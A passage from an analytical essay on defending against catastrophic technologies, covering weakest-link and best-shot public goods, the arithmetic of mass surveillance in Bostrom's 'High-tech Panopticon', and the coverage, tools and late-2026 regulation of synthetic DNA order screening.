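where P(X) is the chance that the system works. To put numbers on this, let v be 1 for every country and let P(X) be 1 − e^(−X), so that each unit of effort removes the same share of the remaining risk. A country acting alone then stops when the chance of success reaches 1 − c. A cost of 0.1 leads it to choose 0.9, and a cost of 0.8 leads it to choose 0.2, which reproduces the five countries.

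| Rule | Chance of success if countries act separately | Chance of success that is best for all five together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Weakest link | 0.20 at most | 0.76 |
| Best shot | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In the best-shot case, the country that supplies the defense gets a net benefit of 0.67, while the other four each get 0.90 without contributing. Each of the four capable countries therefore prefers to wait for another to act. Varian considers it obvious that the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost will act. This doesn't follow when several agents have similar ratios, because once one of them supplies the defense, none of the others will bear the full cost again for a slight improvement.

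The weakest-link case has the largest shortfall, and a simple agreement might not remove it. Raising all five countries' effort to 0.76 would leave the weakest one about 0.4 worse off than before, because effort is such a burden for it. The other four would gain about 1.8 in total, enough to compensate it. Without compensation, the weakest country would have no reason to sign a treaty. Arce and Sandler (2001) cite research by Scott Barrett, who found that the treaties most likely to win agreement are those that achieve little.

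Varian also shows that when costs vary at random, adding agents makes a system that relies on total effort more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable. This is because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with very low costs and somebody with very high costs. If all the agents are identical, the best weakest-link equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, whatever its size. The problem for weakest-link defense is therefore differences between countries, which are likely to be greater in a larger group.

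How efforts combine affects what a law should require. Under the sum rule, a court can hold the party that could have prevented the failure at the lowest cost liable for all of the damage. Varian finds that such strict liability does not work in general under the weakest-link rule. The court has to set a standard of care for everyone and make those who fall short of it pay. Between states, there is usually no court that could collect the payment.

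### Experiments with the three rules

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested whether people behave as the theory predicts. Their subjects played games under each of the three rules, moving in sequence in one version and making sealed bids at the same time in the other. The theory predicts the least free riding (benefiting without contributing) under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. The sequential games strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. Under sealed bids, which make coordination harder, the subjects only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

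In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) examine best-shot behavior in more detail. They had 126 students play one of three games in pairs, for 14 rounds with changing partners. In each round, the players decided how many investment units to buy at 10 cents each. In two of the games, the pair's purchases were added together; the players moved simultaneously in one and in turn in the other. In the third, the best-shot game, the players moved in turn and only the larger purchase counted.

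In both games where players move in turn, a selfish first player should buy nothing and leave the second to buy eight units, which gives the first player $1.14 and the second $0.35. Over the last five rounds, 61 percent of the best-shot pairs did this, compared with 17 percent of the pairs who moved in turn under the sum rule. When pairs under the sum rule moved at the same time, only 1 percent reached the selfish outcome predicted for that game.

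A likely reason is that partners can share the cost under the sum rule, while under best shot the smaller purchase is wasted. A second player who resents paying the whole cost has no good way to split it. Players still built the defense under best shot, at an average level of 7.33 units in the last five rounds, about as high as in the other two games.

That result is encouraging for best-shot defenses, up to a point. The second player in a pair knows that nobody else will step in, but when many capable states can act in no fixed order, each can keep hoping that another will.

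### When one gap exposes everyone

Hirshleifer's original example of a weakest link was an island whose inhabitants build dikes against the sea. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* explains that the lowest dike determines how well the island is protected, whatever the average height. The example works because water reaches the lowest point without having to search for it and, once inside, floods the land behind the other dikes too.

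A defense against human attackers is weakest-link only if the attackers can find the gap and the harm they do through it reaches people who have closed their own gaps. Suppose a defense protects 99 percent of cities against bombs. Attackers who know which cities are unprotected will bomb those, and the rest will be safe. Now suppose 99 percent of laboratories guard a lethal and highly contagious pathogen well. An attacker who knows where the other 1 percent are can steal it there and release it anywhere, so the 99 percent coverage may protect nobody.

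If attackers cannot tell where the gaps are, their attempts fall more or less at random. Let c be the coverage, and suppose the defense always works where it is present. One attempt then fails with a chance of c, and k independent attempts all fail with a chance of

c^k

| Coverage | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
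| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the number of attempts grows tenfold, the uncovered share must shrink tenfold to keep the risk roughly the same. For example, 99 percent coverage protects very well against one attempt but poorly against a hundred.

The formula also applies when an attacker searches for a gap instead of striking at random. At 99 percent coverage, an attacker who can quietly check 100 places before acting has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one gap. Each check works like an extra attempt with no penalty for failure. If every failed attempt leads to an arrest, k is roughly the number of attackers, but if people can try again unnoticed, k is the number of tries and could be far larger. Catching those who fail therefore makes incomplete coverage more useful.

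Whether such coverage is enough also depends on the weapon. At 99 percent coverage, a hundred random attempts produce one success on average. One success falls far short of civilizational devastation if the weapon is a bomb that destroys one city, but it is enough if the weapon is a pathogen that kills billions.

Varian also briefly analyzes an adversary who works to make the system fail. The chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and the outcome is determined by which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacker still keeps attacking. Varian was thinking of computer systems, but the second case describes the apocalyptic residual fairly well, since they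 value destruction so much that hardly any cost will deter them.

### Threshold defenses

Some defenses, called threshold defenses, work once they cover enough people or places, even if the rest remain uncovered. The standard example is herd immunity, in which an infection dies out once enough people are immune. The defense may achieve little until it reaches the threshold, but after that a hold-out (a state, firm or person that does not adopt the defense) does no great harm to others.

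If each participant either joins or does not, the threshold, meaning the number who must join for the defense to work, can be anywhere from one to all of them. A threshold of one gives a best-shot defense, and a threshold of everyone gives a weakest-link defense. Getting everyone to join can be far less likely than getting nearly everyone. Suppose 190 states each have an independent 95 percent chance of adopting some defense. The chance that all of them adopt it is about 1 in 17,000, while the chance that at least 90 percent do is over 99 percent.

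When there is a threshold, a state's reason to join depends on what it expects other states to do. The reason is strong if it expects the total to fall just short, and weak if it expects the total to fall far short or pass easily. *Public Goods* (1993), a survey of laboratory experiments by the economist John Ledyard, reports a study by Suleiman and Rapoport in which people in groups of five held five tokens each. Every member received a fixed reward if the group gave enough tokens. With a threshold of 10 tokens, people gave 53 percent of their tokens and groups succeeded 85 percent of the time. With a threshold of 20, people gave 73 percent, but only 39 percent of groups succeeded. In a follow-up where some members started with more tokens than others, the higher threshold no longer had a significant effect on giving, and the success rate at 20 tokens fell to 12 percent.

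Another study in the survey tested why people hold back. Each of seven people could give up $5 or keep it, and everyone received $10 if at least five of them gave. Sixty-four percent gave. When the experimenters promised refunds if too few people gave, 65 percent did. When they instead reduced the payment to people who kept their money, so that holding out no longer paid more than giving, 93 percent gave. With a threshold of three, refunds raised giving from 51 to 61 percent, and removing the reward for holding out raised it to 86 percent. The stakes were small, and the participants had nothing to fear from one another. Still, the results suggest that people hold out largely to benefit from others' contributions without making their own, and that a threshold defense is more likely to succeed if it also gives its users some benefit that hold-outs don't get.

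### Invention and deployment

A single defense can follow different rules at different stages. For a vaccine, invention is a best-shot problem because one successful laboratory is enough. Production follows the sum rule, since doses from different factories add up. Delivery may only have to reach a threshold, or it may have to succeed separately for each person if anyone left unprotected remains in danger. Software is similar, since one programmer can write a fix, but somebody has to install it on every affected machine.

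Defenders trying to invent a defense have the same advantage as attackers, because only one of many attempts has to succeed. If ten laboratories each have an independent 30 percent chance of developing a defense, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent. The failed attempts cost money but do no other harm. Research of this kind is not a pure best-shot good, since each additional laboratory improves the odds. But if the defense works only when all 190 states adopt it, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of doing so, the overall chance of protection is still only about 1 in 17,500. Funding another ten laboratories would raise the chance of invention to 99.9 percent but barely change the overall chance of protection. Redesigning the defense so that it works at 90 percent adoption would raise that overall chance to about 97 percent.

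The number of actors able to invent a defense is therefore a poor guide to how many have to use it. Research funding does the most good when few actors need to adopt the product, or when its users have their own reasons to adopt it. Deployment becomes a best-shot problem too only if the inventor, operating the defense from its own territory with its own equipment, can protect people who have done nothing.

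## Policing: watching everyone who could do harm

Preventive policing is almost the opposite of a best-shot defense. A state can watch only the people within its reach, and if a single pathogen release is enough, a plotter in any country endangers everyone. Bostrom still considers policing the closest thing to a general answer to Type-1 vulnerabilities, mainly because he thinks the other measures leave larger gaps.

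### Why deterrence fails

Ordinary policing relies heavily on deterrence. Suppose a crime has a chance s of succeeding and would bring the criminal a gain G, while the police have a chance q of imposing a punishment that costs the criminal L. A calculating person commits the crime only if

s × G > q × L

Raising q or L lets the police prevent many crimes they could not have interrupted. But L is close to zero for someone who expects to die in the attack, so any chance of success is enough to make the attack worthwhile. Bostrom therefore considers deterrence inadequate against a sufficiently destructive technology, even if the police caught every perpetrator.

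Deterrence would still stop some people. An extortionist with a nuclear bomb, for example, presumably wants to live to spend the money. But stopping some attackers does little good when there are far more of them than it takes to cause devastation.

The police therefore have to act after somebody starts preparing an attack but before the weapon works. Bostrom says their ability to do this depends on how long the preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether they can tell it apart from things people should remain free to do. He thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could probably stabilize a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

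### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". It works as follows:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. (The Orwellian name is deliberate.) People may take it off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.
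2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings in real time.
3. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
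5. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens view an anonymized feed, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it needs investigating. Encrypting messages would not protect a plotter, because the cameras can record what people type and what is on their screens.

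Bostrom says that if the price of surveillance fell to around $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP, though he does not estimate the actual cost. For 8 billion people, the total would be $1.12 trillion, just under 1 percent of today's world GDP of roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. But in a country with a GDP of $1,000 per person, the system would take 14 percent of national income. If every country has to take part, the rich ones would have to pay for the poor ones.

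The system would probably need fewer watchers than older forms of surveillance did. *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy* (Königs 2022) cites an estimate that about one in thirty East Germans informed for the regime. One officer for every 800 people would mean 10 million officers worldwide. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, about ten of those officers would too, so supervising officers matters for safety as well as privacy.

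### Eight thousand plotters

Among 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000 plotters. Suppose the system catches 99.9 percent of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000:

| | Plotters | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7,992 | about 800,000 |
| Not flagged | 8 | about 7,999 million |

Only about 1 percent of the people flagged are plotters, which happens to be close to two figures Bostrom mentions. He considers an extreme policy of locking up anyone who, judging by unreliable indicators, has a more than 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He also expects that in the "easy nukes" scenario, once a few great cities lay in ruins, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A milder policy would only bar suspects from the necessary equipment and materials.

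The Panopticon reduces the burden of false alarms, because an officer can review each one before police go to anyone's door. At ten minutes each, 800,000 reviews would take about 17,000 officers one working day. But a review helps only if the officer can see something the software missed, and few officers could tell from a video feed what a biologist is putting into a test tube.

The false-alarm rate is also incomplete without a time period. If the software judges everyone once a day and makes independent errors at this rate, it would flag 800,000 innocent people each day and about 290 million different innocent people over a year.

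The other problem is the eight plotters the system misses. Civilization could survive eight bombed cities, but against a pathogen that kills billions, the system has to catch all 8,000 plotters, and at this catch rate the chance of that is only about 1 in 3,000. To have a 90 percent chance of catching them all, the system would have to catch each plotter with a probability of about 99.9987 percent.

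Policing is more useful against weapons that are still hard to make, because most of the plotters it misses would fail. If only about 3 percent of attempts succeed, as in the earlier five-stage example, there is a 22 percent chance that at least one of the eight missed plotters succeeds.

Nobody could easily verify a figure like 99.9 percent. The system's operators would need to observe about 3,000 plots without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one plotter in a thousand. They could test it with staged plots, but real plotters might behave differently.

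Surveillance systems already in use have performed much easier tasks than recognizing a plot. During the Covid pandemic, as Königs describes, Taiwan worked with phone companies to build a "digital fence" that alerted the authorities when somebody in quarantine left the designated place. The software only had to compare a phone's location with an address. Recognizing a plot means inferring what people intend from what they do, and there are few past cases to learn from.

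### States that refuse

Now suppose that 1 percent of the world's people live in a state that refuses to take part. About 80 of the 8,000 plotters live there unwatched, and the other states miss about 8 more. If those other states raise their detection rate to 99.99 percent, the number of plotters missed worldwide falls only from 88 to 81.

Travel makes this worse, since some of the other 7,920 plotters could move to the unwatched state before they begin. The watching states might stop a bomb at the border, but a contagious disease would be much harder to stop.

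Bostrom compares a state that refuses to monitor its population, because it values personal freedom or its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, though the refusing state would put others in far greater danger. He therefore pairs policing with global governance, or with a superpower able to impose monitoring.

### The attacker's dilemma

In 1984 the Irish Republican Army bombed a hotel in Brighton but failed to kill Margaret Thatcher. It announced that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. Computer security specialists counter with what they call the attacker's dilemma. An intruder has to avoid detection at every step of an attack, while the defender needs to detect the intruder only once.

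Let d be the chance that the police recognize any one step of the preparation, and let m be the number of steps that leave them enough time to intervene. If the steps are independent, the chance that a plotter gets through is

(1 − d)^m

| Chance of detection per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
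| 50% | 3% | about 1 in a million | practically zero |

The argument works well when preparation is long and visible. Enriching uranium takes a large plant, specialized equipment and a team whose members might talk. Even a modest risk of detection at each step leaves a plotter little chance of succeeding.

Policing fails when preparation is short or looks ordinary, and both are true of "easy nukes." If the police need a day to respond and the weapon takes an afternoon to build, m is zero and the plotter always gets through, however good the cameras are. If buying a battery for a bomb looks exactly like buying one for a flashlight, the software will flag the plotter no more often than anyone else. The chance of detection at each step then equals the false-alarm rate, which is 0.01 percent if the system wrongly flags one person in 10,000. Even a hundred such steps hardly help, as the first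 row shows.

The number of plotters matters too. A 10 percent chance of detection at each step would stop most plotters from completing a 20-step plan, but nearly a thousand out of 8,000 would still succeed. The chances of detection at different steps are also rarely independent, because a disguise that works once will often work again. Suppose half of the plotters face a 20 percent chance of detection at each step and the other half, who have legitimate laboratory jobs, face none. The average chance per step is still 10 percent, but just over half of all plotters would complete the 20 steps.

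The attacker's dilemma is therefore a good reason to keep dangerous technologies slow and conspicuous to use. It gives little reassurance about a technology that is already quick and easy to use, the kind that led Bostrom to propose the Panopticon.

### Privacy, abuse and legitimacy

Some philosophers have defended very broad surveillance on other grounds. Königs cites J. S. Taylor, who proposed that the state should watch all citizens everywhere and all the time, because law enforcement is already allowed to gather information about past events. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu appeal to the danger of nuclear and biological weapons, and deny that people have a right to privacy that would rule out such surveillance. Michael Hauskeller (2012), writing about their book, grants that they may be right about the need to limit liberty but finds this hard to accept.

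Königs tries to separate what is wrong with surveillance from what merely feels wrong. He imagines a state that collects everyone's data, prevents improper access, and only ever uses the data to enforce just laws. He thinks objecting to such a state's surveillance would be irrational. Collection takes away people's control over their information, but in his view the real harm comes when someone looks at the data or uses it for a bad purpose.

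Real systems lack such guarantees. Employees of the US National Security Agency (NSA) have reportedly used its tools to spy on their partners, and breaches of government and corporate databases have exposed the data of 50 million Turks and 223 million Brazilians. Königs is more worried about governments using surveillance to enforce laws they have no right to enforce. A democracy may decay, and a tyrant may then take over its surveillance system. A democracy's punishments may also be too cruel to be legitimate, which he thinks is true of prison for nonviolent crimes, or its procedures may already fall short of what mainstream theories of democracy require.

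Bostrom partly answers this by saying that the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city, and gives no reason to pursue people for minor offenses. But he also argues that at $140 per person the system would probably save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. To get most of those savings, a state would have to use the system against ordinary crime as well as mass destruction, which is what worries Königs.

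Ćirković objects that creeping surveillance could start a vicious circle in which more control produces more attackers. He argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

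The evidence for this effect is a novel and some general scholarship on totalitarianism, so its size is unknown. How much the effect matters depends on how well the surveillance works. If a system catches half of all plotters, doubling their number cancels the benefit, but if it catches 99.9 percent, their number would have to grow a thousandfold. The danger is greatest while a state is still building the system, when it already oppresses people but does not yet catch many plotters.

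Critics have sometimes treated Bostrom as an advocate of the Panopticon. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* was "a little sloppy" on this point, its author conceded after a reader objected, because Bostrom offers one consideration in favor rather than an overall verdict. Ćirković, himself a critic, thinks that Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, also misunderstand Bostrom, because the measures Bostrom suggests are proportionate to the threat. At a TED conference, Bostrom acknowledged "huge downsides and indeed massive risks", according to Futurism's *Big Brother*. He left open whether worldwide real-time surveillance is a good idea, and Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, concludes that, as things stand, it is not.

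### Safeguards

To reduce the risk of abuse, Bostrom suggests "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they legitimately needed, with the rest redacted or anonymized. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and fairly hard to misuse, though he leaves open how likely this is in practice.

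Requiring more permissions blocks more abuses, but also more justified requests. Suppose there are five independent parties, each with a 10 percent chance of approving an abuse and a 95 percent chance of approving a justified request. If all five must agree, only one abuse in 100,000 gets through, but only 77 percent of justified requests do, far too few for a system that needs to catch nearly every plotter. If three of the five are enough, 99.9 percent of justified requests get through, and so do about 0.9 percent of abuses. The parties would have to decide within minutes. They would also have to stay independent, which a government that wanted to abuse the system would try to prevent.

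Nielsen asks whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning that it would come with very strong guarantees, some of them mathematical. He offers no design, but he sees room for improvement because most existing systems have little outside oversight, and few divide the work among parties with different motives. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done, given how much they know. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi (East Germany's secret police) knew about the typical citizen. Their record is only weak evidence about the Panopticon, though, because Apple cannot arrest him.

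### Building it in advance

Bostrom argues that if we wait for a specific danger to appear before building a surveillance system, there may not be time to build it. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass destruction. The warning could be as short as hours or days, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

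He therefore considers building the system beforehand and keeping it mostly switched off. A state that could switch it on quickly would already have left the semi-anarchic default condition as far as policing is concerned. But a system that has hardly run will have collected little data on ordinary behavior, and the state would first use it fully when mistakes would do the most harm.

Bostrom concedes that even a standby system makes oppression more likely, and he quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Even if the project raised the overall risk of totalitarianism, he thinks the protection might be worth that risk.

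Suppose the vulnerable world hypothesis has a 20 percent chance of being true, and that if it is true, the system would prevent devastation half the time. The system then lowers the risk of devastation by 10 percentage points. If it also raises the risk of permanent world tyranny by 5 points, it is worth building only if the tyranny would be less than twice as bad as the devastation. That is far from obvious, because civilization might recover from losing 15 percent of its people, while a tyranny that never ended could count as an existential catastrophe. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a small increase in the risk of permanent tyranny can outweigh a larger reduction in the risk of devastation.

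Narrower monitoring carries some of the same risk. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favor a plan that would give governments the ability to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, partly by monitoring specialized computer chips. Even under this plan, they rate the risk of a harmful lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium.

### Watching fewer people

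Monitoring produces far fewer false alarms when only a small group could carry out the attack. Suppose only 180,000 specialists could make a certain pathogen. If one person in a million is a plotter, the group would include 0.18 plotters on average, and a system that wrongly flags one person in 10,000 would produce 18 false alarms instead of 800,000. Investigators could look into each one properly.

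American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already have to assess the employees who will have access to them, and federal agencies vet those employees too. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in such rules. Countries do not coordinate them, so an attacker can look for a country with laxer ones. The rules also focus on access to samples, although information and technology are increasingly the main concern.

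He would still start with such partial measures, including closer monitoring of laboratory scientists, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers, such as sellers of synthetic DNA. These measures could work only temporarily. If the technique became easy enough for a hundred million people to use, the same one-in-a-million rate would mean 100 plotters, most of whom would never have worked in a monitored laboratory.

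## Screening: checking orders for synthetic DNA

Bostrom wants sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers more strictly because an attacker may need what they sell. DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, whose sequence carries genetic instructions. A laboratory can send a sequence to a company, which builds the DNA and ships it. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines and cancer treatments, but someone could also use it to make a pathogen. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports that scientists first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, when synthesis cost more than $10 per nucleotide. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

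Screening means checking orders and refusing to sell certain sequences to people who have no good reason to want them. It can stop even a buyer with the laboratory skill that most novices lack.

### What happens to an order

Private firms developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The US government first issued guidance in 2010. A supplier that screens does roughly the following:

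1. *Sequence check.* Software compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. *Customer check.* The supplier confirms who the customer is, for example from an institutional email account, an affiliation and a delivery address.
3. *Human review.* If the software finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use. They may ask for a license or contact the institution's biosafety officer.
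4. *Decision.* The supplier fills the order or refuses it. It may also report the order to the authorities, and it should keep a record.

A match does not prove bad intent, since people who study a pathogen have good reasons to order its DNA. The reviewers have to tell those people apart from everyone else. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that this work costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a paying customer.

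### Why suppliers are easier to cover than people

According to *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026), over 700 companies worldwide sell, resell or distribute custom DNA. That is about one company for every 11 million people. Governments can find these companies far more easily than they can find plotters, and the companies usually want to stay in business. Nobody has to search the population for plotters, because plotters come to the companies to order DNA.

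The supplier also has better evidence than an officer watching a video feed, because it receives the exact sequence before the customer gets the DNA. It has to judge the customer's intentions only if the sequence raises a concern, and people who never order DNA are not affected.

### One supplier that does not screen

Covering 700 companies is much easier than covering 8 billion people, but a single gap can still matter a great deal. Suppose 20 equally popular suppliers could fill a dangerous order, and that those who screen always refuse it. One buyer orders from a single supplier picked at random. Another is willing to try five. A third knows which suppliers don't screen. The chance that each buyer ends up with nothing is:

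| Suppliers that do not screen | Buyer tries one at random | Buyer tries five at random | Buyer knows whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 75% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 55% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 0% |

Each supplier that starts screening adds five percentage points of protection against the first buyer. The coverage formula applies to the second buyer, except that this buyer never asks the same supplier twice. Screening is a weakest-link defense against the third buyer, so it gives no protection if even one of the 20 suppliers doesn't screen.

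If a supplier reports the second buyer's first refusal and this leads to an arrest, the buyer never reaches another supplier. With one gap, that raises the chance of stopping them from 75 to 95 percent. If nobody reports the refusal, the buyer goes to another supplier, whose screening list may be different. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that companies draw up their lists independently, so a customer could try several in the hope that one will not flag the order.

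It also helps if buyers cannot tell which suppliers screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of suppliers to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily identify a supplier that might let an order through.

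Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen orders and 90 percent of those recognize a dangerous one. A buyer who tries one supplier at random then fails 72 percent of the time, but one who can try five without consequences succeeds about 81 percent of the time. These targets would usually stop a buyer who tries only once, but deterring a persistent buyer also requires a risk of being caught. The goals also conflict somewhat, because a public list of certified suppliers helps honest customers but makes gaps in screening easier to find.

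### How much of the market screens

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The count comes from a map compiled by the Geneva-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS).

This is about 10 percent of companies, but probably a much larger share of orders, because a company can screen without advertising it and the biggest companies are the most likely to screen. By 2024, major suppliers commonly screened orders while smaller ones did so inconsistently, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The share of orders is the better measure of protection against a buyer who goes to a well-known company, but the many small companies matter more if the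 buyer shops around.

Screening also varies by region. IBBIS interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, largely because few of those countries have clear rules. A supplier that claims to screen may also do it poorly. Zakaria and colleagues cite an audit in which most suppliers filled orders they should have stopped.

### Proteins designed with AI

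Most screening software checks whether an order resembles known pathogens or toxins. AI tools can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different but the protein may still do the same thing. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screening would catch such redesigns. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, used AI to produce altered versions of harmful proteins and worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies to test and improve the screening software.

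In an early pilot with a known toxin, virtually all of the potentially harmful sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT. A biosecurity official at the US National Security Council advised the researchers that they probably shouldn't distribute the pilot paper. This was a small version of Szilard's dilemma, but unlike Szilard, the researchers had a remedy, because they could update the software before publishing. According to Microsoft's summary of the study, thousands of variants had gone undetected before the update.

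The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that after the update, the tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences. The sequences were computer predictions, so it is unclear how many of the resulting proteins would work. The 3 percent the tools missed is a share of designs, not an attacker's chance of success. Zakaria and colleagues write that later tests of updated tools still found differences in performance.

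The improvement protects people only where suppliers install it. The team deployed the updated algorithms, but nobody appears to have published a count of the suppliers that now use them. If those suppliers handled half of all orders, they would stop about 49 percent of the dangerous designs that buyers order from suppliers at random. At this level of accuracy, persuading more suppliers to screen would do more good than perfecting the software. Raising the detection rate from 97 to 100 percent would add 1.5 percentage points, while bringing in suppliers with another tenth of all orders would add almost 10.

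### Free tools and common standards

A supplier no longer has to write or buy its own software. SecureDNA offers a free screening system, which *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes in terms of sets. Each set contains short sequences of a fixed length:

- α is the safe set, found in most organisms and in common laboratory tools.
- β is the controlled set, taken from sequences that scientists and regulators want to restrict.
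- β′ contains predicted variants of the controlled sequences that should still function.

The system then looks for anything in the protected set:

(β + β′) − α

Adding β′ lets the system catch altered sequences as well as exact copies. Subtracting α removes anything that also occurs in harmless DNA and would cause false alarms. The system is also meant to keep orders private, which matters to companies whose designs are trade secrets.

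IBBIS offers another shared tool, the Common Mechanism, which experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped to develop. IBBIS hosts the tool in Switzerland so that it does not appear to belong to any one country's system. IBBIS also runs a consortium to agree on screening standards. An international standard, ISO 20688-2, has included screening requirements since 2024, though no country has to adopt it.

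Common software also reduces what a buyer can gain by trying one supplier after another. Suppose all 20 suppliers screen and each catches a dangerous order 97 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a buyer who can try all 20 without consequences has a 46 percent chance of finding one that misses the order. If they all use the same software and lists, they will all flag the order or all miss it, and the buyer's chance falls to 3 percent. But a flaw in the common software exposes every supplier at once.

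Writing the screening software is a best-shot problem, since one good team can do it for all 700 companies. But each supplier can still decline to use it, so adoption is not a best-shot problem. Even if the software is free, a supplier has to pay staff to review matches and, as Gammack complains, may lose the order to a competitor that skips screening. In a country with no rules, a supplier that finds something suspicious may have no clear authority to report it to.

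Customers and regulators can't easily tell which suppliers screen orders properly. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that there is no agreed way to verify screening, so a careless supplier can make the same claims as a careful one. Common standards would make those claims testable, but suppliers that don't want to screen would still need a reason to submit to testing.

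### Rules in late 2026

Governments can supply that reason, but most of the rules either leave out part of the market or are still proposals:

| Place | Measure | Status | Does it bind suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued on 5 November 2026 | Phased in, with full force in October 2027 | Only if they sell to federally funded buyers |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | Proposed in January 2026 | It would |
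| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | It would |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Published | No, it only recommends |
| China | No national screening guidance | None | No, though some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the new American policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers instead of taking their word for it, and the verified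 screening systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. That should make it much riskier for a buyer to try one certified supplier after another.

A violation of the policy can immediately end a researcher's funding, bar them from federal money for up to five years, and count against their whole institution. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of the research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on available funding.

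Congress could close the gap for private buyers. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that S. 3741 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026 and was still in committee that autumn. Major American DNA companies support legislation for the whole market. Such support is unusual for an industry, but it makes sense because the law would make their competitors bear the same costs.

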